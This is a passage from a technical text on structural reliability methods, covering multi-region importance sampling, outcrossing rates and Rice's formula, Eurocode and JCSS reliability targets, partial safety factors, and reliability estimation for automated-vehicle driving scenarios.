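Because the sum covers all the design points, not just the one the sample was drawn around, a sample that lands in another region no longer gets a huge weight. For the part that cracks at 3 standard deviations of heat or cold, with half of the samples drawn around each design point, no failure has a weight above 0.022. Reaching a 10% error takes 339 samples in total, the same number that one region needed alone.

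If the regions barely overlap, setting π_k in proportion to Φ(−β_k) is close to optimal. Suppose the part tolerates cold down to 3.5 standard deviations. Proportional weights give the cold point 15% of the samples, and reaching a 10% error takes about 350 samples. It takes 560 with equal weights and about 1,300 if the cold point gets 1%, so it is safer to give a doubtful region too many samples than too few. Kinnear and DiazDelaO use Markov chains that rarely cross from one region to another, so the number of samples in a region is a poor guide to its probability, and they correct the mixture weights using the original density.

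A better method exists for flat surfaces, because the probability P_k of each condition is then exactly Φ(−β_k). *Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability* (2025) describes it for linear structures. The analyst picks a condition with probability proportional to P_k, draws a sample from that condition's failure set and counts how many conditions the sample violates. The estimate is the average of 1/count over the samples, multiplied by the sum of the P_k. For the rope and hook, 94% of samples violate one condition and 6% violate both, so about 150 samples give an error of 1%.

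*Power Grid Reliability Estimation via Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2021) uses a similar mixture for linear limits in a power grid. The estimate still has high variance when several violations are likely at once, so the method adjusts the mixture weights during the run.

An analyst can leave out design points whose regions are too improbable to matter, but being close to another design point is a weaker reason to leave one out. With two conditions at β = 3 and a correlation of 0.9, sampling around only one design point takes about 1,100 samples for a 10% error. At a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 400,000, ten times as many as plain Monte Carlo. In a mixed system, each important cut set needs a sampling density at its own joint design point.

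### Recent methods on systems with several regions

Several recent methods look for the failure regions and fit the mixture at the same time. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) tests one such method on a series system with two inputs, four failure regions and a failure probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. The typical error was 4.5% with four sampling densities and 34% with two. Each region has a local design point, two of them at a distance of 4 from the origin and two at 4.21, and the second-order estimates at all four points sum to 6.5 × 10⁻⁵. Helal and Elvira argue that methods based on most probable points can fail here because there are only two such points, but this count leaves out the two local design points that are slightly farther away.

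Extra densities do not always help. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), an older method sometimes did worse with more densities on a similar four-region system, especially at small failure probabilities.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO compared methods on a system of two vibrating masses with two separate failure regions, one about three times as probable as the other. In a version with 100 inputs, an established method's estimates had a coefficient of variation of 6%, but their mean was 7.9 × 10⁻⁶, about a third of the reference value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Estimates from their own method averaged 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. Their method uses a limited number of starting failures, at most ten by default, and they warn that it will almost certainly underestimate the failure probability if a system has more important failure regions than the limit.

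## Estimating failure at any time during operation

A structure in service can fail at any moment, so it acts as a very large series system with a failure condition for each instant. *Time-variant reliability using time-dependent surrogate models* (2026) distinguishes the instantaneous failure probability, which applies to one moment, from the cumulative failure probability, which covers an interval. Knowing the instantaneous probability at every moment is not enough to calculate the cumulative probability.

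Suppose the rope with β = 3 hangs for 50 years and never weakens. Its failure probability in any single year is 0.00135. If the load never changes, a rope that survives the first day survives all 50 years, so the cumulative probability is also 0.00135. If each year brings a new, independent load, the cumulative probability is 0.047. Replacing the rope every year would raise it to 0.065, because each new rope might be weak.

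### The outcrossing rate

Loads such as wind vary continuously and do not divide into independent trials. Engineers therefore count outcrossings, which are passages from the safe set to the failure set. The outcrossing rate is the expected number per unit time:

ν⁺(t) = lim P(g(t) > 0 and g(t + Δt) ≤ 0) / Δt, as Δt → 0.

A structure that fails between time 0 and time T has either failed at the start or crossed at least once. The probability of at least one crossing cannot exceed the expected number of crossings, because a history with three crossings counts once in the probability and three times in the expectation. This gives an upper bound:

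p_f(0, T) ≤ P(g(0) ≤ 0) + ∫ ν⁺(t) dt, for t from 0 to T.

The largest instantaneous probability in the interval is a lower bound.

### Rice's formula

In the 1940s, Stephen Rice derived the rate at which a stationary Gaussian process crosses a threshold from below. Let x(t) be a displacement with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let its velocity v have standard deviation σ_v. To cross a threshold b from below within a short time dt, x must be moving upwards and be less than v dt below b. The crossing rate is therefore the probability density of x at b, multiplied by the average upward velocity, with downward velocities counted as zero.

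The two factors can be computed separately because the displacement and velocity of such a process are independent at any given instant. The density at b is e^(−b²/2σ²)/(σ√(2π)), and the average upward velocity is σ_v/√(2π). Their product is Rice's formula:

ν⁺(b) = (σ_v / 2πσ) e^(−b²/2σ²).

The factor in front is the rate of upward crossings of zero. If that rate is 1 per second and the threshold is 5σ, the structure crosses the threshold e^(−12.5) = 0.0000037 times per second on average, or 0.0022 times in ten minutes. The probability of starting above the threshold, Φ(−5), adds only 0.0000003. Lowering the threshold by a tenth, to 4.5σ, raises the expected number of crossings in ten minutes to 0.024. *Monte Carlo Integration with adaptive variance selection* (2019) applies the outcrossing approach to the top floor of a building. The rate doubles there because the floor must not sway too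 far in either direction.

### Independent and clustered crossings

No exact solution is known for the probability that a randomly excited structure crosses a threshold at least once, as Bucher and Macke (2002), in *Time-variant reliability*, point out. The usual approximation treats crossings as independent events. Their number then has a Poisson distribution, the probability of no crossing is e^(−νT), and

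p_f ≈ 1 − e^(−νT).

At 5σ the Poisson estimate is nearly equal to the upper bound, which is the expected number of crossings. At 4σ the expected number in ten minutes is 0.20 and the Poisson estimate is 0.18. At 3σ the expected number is 6.7, which is useless as a bound on a probability, while the Poisson estimate is 0.999.

The Poisson formula overestimates the failure probability of a lightly damped structure. Such a structure vibrates close to its natural frequency and its amplitude changes slowly, so one crossing is often followed by another a period later. The same expected number of crossings therefore falls into fewer separate episodes. Erik Vanmarcke's 1975 approximation reduces the rate, more so when the response has a narrower range of frequencies. For a structure with 1% of critical damping under white noise, an excitation that contains all frequencies equally, it lowers the ten-minute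 failure probability at 5σ from 0.0022 to about 0.0013.

Inputs that stay constant also cause crossings to cluster, because a weak structure may cross many times while a strong one may never cross. In the rope example, treating the 50 years as independent gave a failure probability of 0.065 instead of 0.047. To account for this, *Methods for Time‐Dependent Reliability and Sensitivity Analysis* computes the probability of a first crossing for fixed values of the constant inputs, then uses FORM or SORM to average over those values.

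The order of events matters too when earlier loads have damaged the structure. *A two-level Kriging-based approach with active learning for solving time-variant risk optimization* (2020) describes plain Monte Carlo as the only general method when failure depends on the entire load history. It proposes fast approximations of the model to make the simulation practical.

### The PHI2 method

Rice's formula requires a Gaussian response. For other problems, Andrieu-Renaud, Sudret and Lemaire (2004), in *The PHI2 method*, obtain the outcrossing rate with the ordinary tools of FORM. They treat a crossing as a parallel system of two conditions: the structure is safe at time t and has failed at t + Δt. One FORM analysis at each time gives β and α, and then

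ν⁺(t) ≈ Φ₂(β(t), −β(t + Δt); −α(t)·α(t + Δt)) / Δt,

where Φ₂ is the joint distribution function of two standard normal variables whose correlation follows the semicolon.

UQ[py]Lab's *RELIABILITY* gives an example in which a strength with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.3 declines by 0.01 per unit of time. The load is a Gaussian process with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5, and the correlation between its values at two times Δt apart is e^(−(Δt/10)²). At the start, β = 3.43. With Δt = 0.001, the method gives a rate of 6.3891 × 10⁻⁵, and the exact value is 6.3889 × 10⁻⁵.

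By t = 50 the decline in strength has raised the rate to 8.4 × 10⁻⁴. Integrating the exact rate over the 50 time units and adding the initial failure probability gives an upper bound of 0.016 on the probability of failure during the structure's life. The instantaneous probability at t = 50 is 0.005, so quoting it instead could understate the risk by a factor of three.

If the time step is too long, the load can exceed the strength and fall back within a single step, and the calculation misses the crossing. In this example, a step of 10 gives a rate of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, although the true average over that step is 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. If the step is too short, small errors in the two FORM analyses dominate the result. With Δt = 0.001, the joint probability is only 6.4 × 10⁻⁸, and underestimating β(t + Δt) by 0.0001 more than doubles the computed rate, so both analyses need tight convergence tolerances. Sudret's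 *Analytical derivation of the outcrossing rate in time-variant reliability problems* (2008) gives analytical expressions for the rate, and UQ[py]Lab's documentation describes one of them as more stable.

### The most probable excitation

The response of a vibrating structure depends on the whole history of the shaking. To find a design point, the analyst writes that history as a list of independent standard normal variables u₁ to u_n. In the simplest version, each variable sets the strength of the random force during one short time step. Each point in u-space is then a complete history of the shaking, and the design point is the most probable history that brings the response to the threshold at a chosen time.

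For a linear structure the response at time t is a weighted sum, x(t) = a(t)·u. The weights come from the impulse response function, which describes how the structure moves after a single sharp push. The limit-state surface x(t) = b is flat, so no search is necessary:

β = b/|a| and u* = b a/|a|².

Suppose there are three time steps, and a push of one standard deviation at each step changes the displacement at time t by 1, −2 and 2 mm respectively. Then |a| = 3. For a threshold of 9 mm, β = 3 and u* = (1, −2, 2), which produces a displacement of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 mm. The most probable dangerous excitation pushes back and forth in rhythm with the structure's own swing, and pushes hardest when a push has the most effect on the displacement at time t.

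The length |a| is the standard deviation of the response, so Φ(−β) is the exact probability that the response exceeds the threshold at time t. This probability applies only to that instant, and every other moment has its own design point.

### Au and Beck's sampling method

Au and Beck (2001), in *First Excursion Probabilities for Linear Systems by Very Efficient Importance Sampling*, call the failure set for one response at one moment an elementary failure region. They found that many design points near the most probable one contribute to the cumulative probability, so their sampling density covers all the elementary regions instead of a single design point. Because each region has a flat boundary, the analyst can sample as for the rope and hook, with one failure condition for each time step k. The impulse response function gives β_k and α_k. To generate an excitation that makes the response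 exceed the threshold at step k, the analyst draws a standard normal vector and replaces its component along α_k with a draw from the part of the normal distribution beyond β_k. Each sample again counts as 1/J, where J is now the number of time steps at which the response exceeds the threshold.

In the ten-minute example at 5σ, steps of 0.01 seconds give 60,000 elementary regions, whose probabilities sum to 0.017. An excursion above the threshold lasts about 0.08 seconds on average, or eight steps, so the failure probability is about an eighth of that sum, which agrees with Rice's formula. If the crossings are isolated, J varies only moderately, and about 50 samples give a 10% error, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need about 45,000. The required number of samples hardly changes with the threshold, but it rises when crossings cluster, because J then varies more.

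### Nonlinear structures

When a structure yields or its stiffness changes, x(t) is no longer a weighted sum of the u's. The limit-state surface is then curved, and the analyst has to search for the design point, running a dynamic simulation at every step. Koo, Der Kiureghian and Fujimura (2005), in *Design-point excitation for non-linear random vibrations*, describe a shortcut for elastic oscillators with one moving mass under white noise. If the mass is held at the threshold and released, it swings back to rest. The most probable path to the threshold is this motion reversed in time, so one simulation of the release gives the design point. A structure that yields does not retrace its path in this way, so it needs the full search.

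The traditional way to handle nonlinearity is equivalent linearisation, which replaces the structure with a linear one chosen to minimise the mean squared error. Because a linear structure under Gaussian excitation has a Gaussian response, this can give badly wrong probabilities for rare, large displacements. In 2007 Fujimura and Der Kiureghian published tail-equivalent linearisation, which chooses the linear structure at the design point instead:

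1. Fix a threshold b and a time t, and search for u*.
2. Compute the weights of the tangent plane, a = b u*/|u*|².
3. Find the impulse response function that produces these weights. It defines the tail-equivalent linear system.
4. Apply Rice's formula, Vanmarcke's approximation or other linear theory to that system.

The linear system's probability of exceeding b at time t is the FORM estimate for the real structure. Each threshold gives a different linear system, so the method can capture a non-Gaussian response. *Multi-Component Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Analysis Using Tail-Equivalent Linearization Method* (Broccardo and Der Kiureghian, 2012) applied it to an asymmetric one-storey building shaken in two horizontal directions, and the results agreed closely with 100,000 Monte Carlo runs. The paper recommends the traditional method when only the mean and variance of the response matter,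 because it takes much less computation.

Most of the computation goes into gradients, so the amount of computation depends on the number of variables. *Further Development of the Tail-Equivalent Linearization Method for Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics* (Broccardo, 2014) analysed a yielding oscillator shaken for 15 seconds. Representing the shaking in steps of 0.01 seconds required 1,500 variables. Representing it as a sum of sine and cosine waves up to 10 hertz required 400 and gave nearly the same results, because higher frequencies hardly affected the response. The response also has to be differentiable at the design point, so the material model may need smoothing where it changes abruptly from elastic to yielding.

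One design point can be used for several strengths of shaking. If the excitation is c times as strong, the same physical history still reaches the threshold, but β falls to β/c. For example, if β = 3, shaking 1.5 times as strong gives β = 2 and raises the instantaneous probability from 0.00135 to 0.023. Broccardo cautions that the linear approximation can be inaccurate for some combinations of shaking intensity and material properties.

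Like FORM, the method provides no measure of its own error. With 1,000 variables, almost all excitation histories lie between 28 and 35 units from the origin, while the design point in one of Broccardo's examples is only 3.1 units away. The accuracy therefore depends on whether the tangent plane still fits the surface far to the side of the design point. For structures that soften as they deform, which include most civil structures, the surface lies beyond the plane in some places and in front of it in others, so the errors largely cancel. For structures that stiffen, the surface can break up into patches of safety and failure, and FORM does not work. Broccardo advises caution when there is no physical reason to expect the errors to cancel.

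Earthquake shaking builds up and dies away, so the original method needs a separate search for each moment. Broccardo's version uses one search to approximate the design points at all times, then applies Au and Beck's sampling method to estimate the probability of a first crossing. It gave good estimates for five kinds of changing excitation. The study left open whether tail-equivalent linearisation works for structures that deteriorate during the shaking.

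## Setting a reliability target and judging what a computed probability means

An engineer needs a target β to judge whether a design's computed β is high enough. In Europe the target comes from EN 1990, the Eurocode that sets the basis for structural design. For ordinary buildings, BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002) gives a target β of 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.000072, or one in 14,000. The target for a single year is 4.7, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.0000013. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) lists the targets for all three consequence classes.

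| Consequences of failure | β, one year | p_f | β, 50 years | p_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.2 | 0.0000001 | 4.3 | 0.0000085 |
| Middle | 4.7 | 0.0000013 | 3.8 | 0.000072 |
| Low | 4.2 | 0.000013 | 3.3 | 0.00048 |

These targets are for collapse and similar failures. For lasting damage that only makes a structure less usable, the 50-year target for β is 1.5, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 15.

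In the middle class, the one-year and 50-year targets are nearly equivalent if failures in different years are independent, since 50 × 0.0000013 is 0.000065. Inputs that stay constant, such as strength, make the years dependent. *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making* (Köhler, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that this dependence can be ignored if the importance factors of the constant inputs add up to less than 0.5. Above that, a structure can meet one target and miss the other. The one-year target matters most for a structure that deteriorates. Under the 50-year target alone, the entire permitted failure probability of 0.000072, which is 56 times the one-year limit, could fall in the final year.

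The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of experts, also takes account of what it costs to make a structure safer. JCSS's *Target Reliability* gives these tentative one-year values of β:

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

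The consequence class depends on the combined cost of construction and failure, divided by the cost of construction. Consequences are minor if this ratio is below about 2, moderate from 2 to 5 and large from 5 to 10. Above 10, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may show that the structure should not be built. The table's central value, a reliability index of 4.2, applies to the most common case and allows ten times the failure probability of EN 1990's 4.7. *Target Reliability II* (Köhler, 2025) gives the same table for the international standard ISO 2394. The current edition of ISO 2394, *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015), entered a periodic review in July 2025.

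The second generation of EN 1990 keeps 3.8 as its central value, according to Formichi, who chairs the committee responsible for the standard (*EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’*, 2025). National authorities choose the actual targets. The new edition also adds one class below the existing three and one above.

### How committees choose a target

Codes had no formal reliability targets before 1970, according to Vrouwenvelder. One way to set them is to compute β for structures that follow the existing rules and adopt a typical value. The reasoning is that society has accepted the risk from these structures and can afford to build them. But this method can't show whether the old rules wasted money. Köhler adds that many old design formulas contain cautious assumptions that vary between formulas, so two structures with the same computed β may not be equally safe.

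The alternative is to compare the cost of extra safety with the losses it prevents. In Vrouwenvelder's simplified version, strengthening a structure by an amount X costs C₁ per unit and reduces its annual failure probability to P = e^(−X/a). If failure costs C_f and the structure serves for n years, the expected total cost is

C₀ + C₁X + nC_fP,

which is lowest when P = aC₁/(nC_f).

Suppose a building costs 10 million dollars, its failure would cost 50 million, and cutting P tenfold costs 50,000. Then aC₁ is 50,000/ln 10, or about 21,700, and over 50 years the best P is 0.0000087, which gives β = 4.3. If failure cost twice as much, β would rise only to 4.45, so a rough estimate of the losses is good enough. If the tenfold cut cost 500,000, as it might in an existing building, β would fall to 3.75. This is why JCSS recommends lower targets for existing structures.

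Köhler's version discounts future losses and allows for replacing the structure. With 3% interest and an expected life of 50 years, n falls from 50 to 1/(0.03 + 0.02) = 20, and the best P rises to 0.000022, or β = 4.1.

The cheapest design may still put too many people at risk. Köhler therefore also limits P by requiring society to keep paying for safety until saving one more life would cost more than it is willing to pay. He puts that amount at 2.8 million dollars for the United States, at 3% interest. If a collapse would kill ten people on average, the limit on P is 21,700 × 0.05/(10 × 2.8 million), or about 0.000038, and the cheapest design already meets it. With twenty deaths the limit is 0.000019, and the building has to be stronger than the cheapest design.

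These amounts measure what a country can afford, and Köhler warns against reading them as the value of a person's life. The figure for Mali is 48,000 dollars. With the same building costs and ten deaths, the limit there would be about 0.0023, some 60 times the American one. A limit on each person's risk avoids this difference. In Vrouwenvelder's version, the annual failure probability multiplied by the probability that a collapse kills the person must stay below a chosen multiple of 0.00001. He notes that the probability of being killed in a collapse is hard to assess.

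### From a target to a partial factor

Most designers use partial factors and never compute β. They divide a cautious estimate of strength by one factor, multiply the load by another, and check that the reduced strength exceeds the increased load. These two figures, called design values, come from the design point. If the limit-state surface is flat and the inputs are normal, each input at the design point is |α|β standard deviations from its mean.

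EN 1990 fixes |α| at 0.8 for resistance and 0.7 for the load effect. With β = 3.8, the design resistance is 3.04 standard deviations below the mean, and the actual resistance falls below it with probability 0.0012. The design load effect is 2.66 standard deviations above the mean, and the actual load effect exceeds it with probability 0.0039.

For a lognormal strength with a coefficient of variation of 10%, the factor takes three steps:

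1. The design value is e^(−0.8 × 3.8 × 0.10), or 0.738 of the median.
2. The characteristic value, which 95% of specimens exceed, is e^(−1.645 × 0.10), or 0.848 of the median.
3. The partial factor is 0.848/0.738 = 1.15.

The Eurocode for concrete now lets designers adjust its factors with a similar calculation. *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete* (2026) gives the formula as

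γ = e^(α_R β V) / μ,

where μ is the ratio of the mean to the characteristic value. V combines the scatter in the material, the dimensions and the design formula itself. If better quality control reduced V from 10% to 7% in the example, the factor would fall from 1.15 to 1.10.

### When fixed α values fail

The true α values depend on the structure, and finding them takes a reliability analysis. Fixed values let a committee set the factor for steel without knowing whether wind, snow or a crowd will load the beam. The price is that β varies between designs that all just pass the check. For a normal strength and load effect with standard deviations σ_R and σ_E, the β of such a design is

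3.8 × (0.8σ_R + 0.7σ_E) / √(σ_R² + σ_E²).

| σ_E/σ_R | Values of α (strength, load) | Actual β | p_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.8, 0.7 | 3.42 | 0.00031 |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.7 | 4.03 | 0.000028 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.00025 |
| 7.6 | 0.8, 0.7 | 3.03 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.4, 1.0 | 3.93 | 0.000042 |

EN 1990 allows the standard pair of sensitivity factors when the ratio of the load's standard deviation to the strength's is between 0.16 and 7.6. Outside that range, the designer uses 1.0 for the input with the larger standard deviation and 0.4 for the other. The standard pair works well when strength and load are about equally uncertain, but near the upper end of the range it gives 17 times the intended failure probability.

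### Calibrating a whole code

A design code applies the same few factors to thousands of different structures, so no choice of factors can give all of them the same reliability index β. Engineers usually calibrate the factors by picking representative designs and minimising the sum of (β_i − β_t)², where β_i is the index of design i and β_t is the target. Köhler reports that the exact form of this penalty matters much less than the choice of target.

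The Eurocodes use factors of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.50 for variable loads. A formal optimisation for the second generation gave very different values: 1.20 for permanent loads, 1.60 for floor loads, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. Formichi quotes *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, in which Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues gave reasons for caution. They considered the theoretical basis questionable, saw no poor track record that called for such a change, and noted its possible economic consequences. They also found that the existing factors meet the 50-year target of 3.8 on average.

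Reliability varies widely around that average. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) found that, across a large set of designs, average lifetime reliability generally exceeded the target, but a non-negligible share of designs fell short. In Köhler's calculations for steel, concrete and timber, β varied with the mix of permanent and variable load by about as much as the targets differ between the lowest and highest consequence classes.

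His one-year values were also systematically below the targets. He thinks it more likely that the target is too high than that the structures are not reliable enough, because 4.7 is high compared with earlier codes and with the results of cost optimisation, and he could find no documentation of its origin. The 2025 study also concludes that the one-year requirement is conservative.

### A notional value or a degree of belief

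EN 1990:2002 describes failure probabilities as "only notional values" for calibrating codes and comparing structures. On this view, p_f is useful for ranking designs if everyone uses the same distributions and formulas, but it doesn't predict how many structures will collapse.

The notional view rules out some comparisons between computed failure probabilities and everyday accident risks. Suppose an office meets the one-year target and a collapse would kill a given occupant with probability 0.1. The occupant's annual risk of dying in a collapse is then 0.00000013. Vrouwenvelder gives the annual risk of dying in an accident at home as one in 9,000, about 850 times as high. But the home figure includes accidents of every cause, while the office figure excludes collapses caused by mistakes in design or construction.

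On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses what someone knows. Two engineers with different measurements can give different failure probabilities for the same bridge without either making a mistake, and a new measurement can change p_f although the bridge stays the same. Köhler, who treats Bayesian decision theory as the foundation for engineering decisions, argues that reliability is an attribute of the analysis and that engineers who treat it as a property of the structure misunderstand it. Tyagi, de Beer and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Structural Reliability Analysis in High Dimensions with Tensor Trains*, compute such a probability for a fibre composite after updating their knowledge of the material with a limited number of strain measurements.

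On the Bayesian view, the analyst must also account for doubts about the model and the chance that somebody misread a drawing, because a real degree of belief includes them. A code calculation that omits them gives a notional result even for a Bayesian.

### Human error

EN 1990 warns that the actual frequency of failure depends significantly on human error, which partial factors do not cover. JCSS likewise states that its targets apply to structures as designed, not as built. Codes address such errors separately, through design checks and site inspections. The second-generation Eurocode also requires robustness, which means an unforeseen event should not cause disproportionate damage.

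This separation makes it hard to test a computed p_f against collapse statistics. Suppose a country has a million ordinary buildings that exactly meet the one-year target. The calculation predicts 1.3 collapses a year. If mistakes bring down another 1 in 100,000 buildings each year, the country will record about 11 collapses a year, nearly nine times the prediction. That total would not show that the calculation was wrong. To test it, investigators would have to sort the collapses by cause and wait many years for enough that were not due to mistakes.

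Köhler shows that a target from cost optimisation can still be valid when P leaves out gross errors. The best strength depends on how much P falls as the structure gets stronger, and adding a constant to P does not change that. In the earlier example, the best design had P = 0.0000087. If gross errors added 0.0001 a year, the total failure probability would be 12 times as high, but the same design would still be the cheapest. This holds if extra strength hardly helps when someone has made a gross error. If it does help, the best design is stronger than the calculated one.

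### Tails that the data do not show

Even without mistakes, p_f depends on the far tails of the input distributions, where there are few or no observations. Suppose a rope has a known strength of 45 kN, and its largest load in a year has a mean of 25 kN and a standard deviation of 4 kN. The table compares three common distributions with that mean and standard deviation.

| Distribution of the load | 5th percentile (kN) | Median (kN) | 95th percentile (kN) | Probability of exceeding 45 kN |
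|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18.4 | 25.0 | 31.6 | 0.0000003 |
| Lognormal | 19.0 | 24.7 | 32.1 | 0.00008 |
| Gumbel | 19.8 | 24.3 | 32.5 | 0.0009 |

The lognormal and Gumbel curves differ by at most 0.8 kN between the 5th and 95th percentiles. In a 50-year record, the sampling error is about 0.9 kN at the 5th percentile and 1.5 kN at the 95th, so the data may well be insufficient to determine which curve is right. Yet the Gumbel distribution gives a failure probability 12 times as high as the lognormal and about 3,000 times as high as the normal. The choice of distribution has affected real targets. According to a note in EN 1990:2002, the evaluations of β used normal distributions for variable loads for simplicity, although extreme-value distributions such as the Gumbel would be more appropriate.

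In *Convex Models of Uncertainty in Applied Mechanics* (1990), Yakov Ben-Haim and Isaac Elishakoff cited this kind of sensitivity as a reason not to rely on failure probabilities. They proposed describing the inputs by a bounded set and designing for the worst case in it. The engineer then doesn't have to specify the tail of a distribution, but still has to decide how large the set is, and 50 years of records provide little information about the largest possible load. Designing for the worst case also gives the engineer no way to weigh the cost of safety against the risk.

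Engineers can also agree on a distribution and use p_f only for comparisons. All three distributions rank a 48 kN rope as safer than a 45 kN one. Köhler similarly argues that when new factors are calibrated to the average β of an existing code, errors in the assumed distributions largely cancel, as long as they affect all the designs in the same way. The errors may not cancel when comparing a light roof that could collapse under snow with a heavy arch whose main uncertainty is the strength of its stone.

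### Inherent variability and lack of knowledge

Engineers often divide uncertainty into inherent variability (aleatory), such as next year's strongest wind, and lack of knowledge (epistemic), such as doubt about the average strength of a new material. In *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009), Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. The same uncertainty can therefore change category from one study to another.

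They also warned that lack of knowledge can make failures dependent. Suppose 100 bridges of the same design each have a failure probability of 0.001. If the uncertainty comes from separate local loads, the probability that at least one bridge fails is 9.5%. If it comes entirely from doubt about a formula that all the designs share, all 100 fail with probability 0.001, and otherwise none does. Each bridge's p_f and the expected number of failures, 0.1, are the same in both cases, but an authority responsible for all the bridges faces very different risks.

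EN 1990 requires a lower design value when designers determine a strength from fewer tests. With unlimited tests, the design value is 3.04 standard deviations below the mean, as before. If the scatter is not known beforehand, this multiplier is 11.4 with four tests and 4.51 with ten. If the tests show a lognormal strength with 10% scatter, the designer may use 0.32 of the median after four tests, 0.64 after ten and 0.74 after an unlimited number.

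### Counting how badly the limit is exceeded

A failure probability is the same whether the failing beams sag a millimetre too far or collapse. The buffered failure probability, which Rockafellar and Royset proposed in 2010, also depends on how far g falls below zero. To compute it, the analyst raises the failure threshold from zero until the average g of the outcomes below it is zero. The buffered failure probability is the probability that g falls below this threshold. More severe failures require a higher threshold to bring the average up to zero, so they increase the buffered probability.

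For the rope with β = 3, the threshold is 1.5 kN. The buffered failure probability therefore includes ropes that survive with less than 1.5 kN to spare, and it is 0.0035 instead of 0.00135. Broccardo and Royset convert it into a buffered reliability index b in the usual way, by setting Φ(−b) equal to it. For a flat surface, b is the solution of

φ(b)/Φ(−b) = β,

which gives 2.69 for the rope.

Their 2026 paper compares two loads on the same structure, one with a generalised extreme value distribution and the other lognormal. Both give a failure probability of 0.000245, so the ordinary β is 3.49 in each case. The buffered index is 3.19 for the first load and 3.21 for the lognormal load, and Broccardo and Royset conclude that the structure with the lognormal load is safer. However, these indices correspond to probabilities of about 0.00070 and 0.00067, which differ by only 5%, far less than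 the uncertainty about the tails in most real problems.

The buffered probability also depends on how the engineer writes g. Replacing g by g³ leaves p_f unchanged, but it gives severe failures more weight in the average and raises the rope's buffered probability from 0.0035 to 0.0062. Hasofer and Lind's distance removed this dependence from β. To use the buffered probability, the engineer has to choose a g whose size measures the harm, such as the cost of repair, and use it for every design being compared.

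## Applying the methods to automated vehicles and controllers

Engineers can treat a collision between an automated car and other traffic as a failure condition, like the collapse of a beam. They start from a type of traffic situation, called a logical scenario, such as another car cutting in. The random inputs are the speeds, distances and timings that vary within that scenario. A simulator runs the scenario with one set of these values and returns a safety margin, from which the engineers build g. The margin may be the smallest distance to another vehicle or the time to collision, which is the time until impact if both vehicles kept their present speeds.

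The resulting p_f applies to one random situation of that type. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) defines the overall probability of failure as the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from all those it encounters in operation. This is the sum of the logical scenarios' p_f values, each multiplied by that logical scenario's share of all the scenarios encountered.

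### A worked example: the end of a traffic jam

Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a stationary queue. It detects the queue at a distance D, begins to brake after a delay t and then slows at a constant rate a. It covers 25t metres before braking and 25²/(2a) metres while braking, so

g = D − 25t − 312.5/a.

The detection distance is normal with a mean of 125 m and a standard deviation of 12 m. The delay is normal with a mean of 1 second and a standard deviation of 0.2. The deceleration is lognormal with a median of 6.25 m/s², and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.15. If the three are independent, matching percentiles gives D = 125 + 12u₁, t = 1 + 0.2u₂ and a = 6.25e^(0.15u₃), and therefore

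g = 100 + 12u₁ − 5u₂ − 50e^(−0.15u₃).

At the origin, g = 50, so a typical car stops with 50 m to spare. Starting there, the first three HL-RF steps reach points at distances of 3.332, 3.205 and 3.202 from the origin, and β = 3.202.

| Input | Median | At the design point | α² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection distance (m) | 125 | 97.0 | 0.53 |
| Delay (s) | 1.0 | 1.19 | 0.09 |
| Deceleration (m/s²) | 6.25 | 4.66 | 0.37 |

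The most probable collision combines late detection with weak braking, and the delay contributes little. FORM gives a failure probability of 0.000683. The surface bends slightly around the origin, with κ = −0.057 in one direction and 0 in the other, because braking distance grows at an increasing rate as deceleration falls. Breitung's SORM formula accounts for this curvature and raises the estimate to 0.000756. Numerical integration gives 0.000762, so FORM is 10% too low and SORM is within 1%. Sampling around the design point needs about 370 runs for a 10% error, while plain Monte Carlo needs about 131,000.

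The car fails to stop in about one of every 1,300 approaches. If it reaches the end of a traffic jam once every 1,000 km, that is about one collision per 1.3 million km.

### The optiSLang study

Engineers at Daimler and the software company Dynardo analysed a more realistic traffic jam with Dynardo's program optiSLang. The car followed another vehicle, which suddenly changed lanes and revealed the jam. The simulation ran the control unit's real code, and failure meant a time to collision below a set limit. Most (2019), in *Safety Assessment and Uncertainty Quantification of Automated Driver Assistance Systems*, presents the approach as an adaptation of reliability methods from structural mechanics. Ansys' *Safety Assessment of Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2021), written by the engineers, describes the application.

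Nine inputs were continuous, including the speeds of the lead vehicle and the queue. Three were discrete: the number of lanes, the class of the lead vehicle and the direction in which it pulls out. Discrete inputs put steps into the limit-state surface even when g is otherwise smooth. For instance, if the lead vehicle is a lorry one time in five, every value of u above 0.84 represents a lorry, and g can jump at that value. Each combination of discrete values can have its own design point.

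The engineers fitted a fast approximation of the simulator to 1,000 of its runs. They then ran gradient-based searches on the approximation from many starting points, holding the discrete inputs fixed during each search. They found 20 design points and centred a normal sampling density on each. They used FORM only to locate the design points, and estimated the failure probability from the samples.

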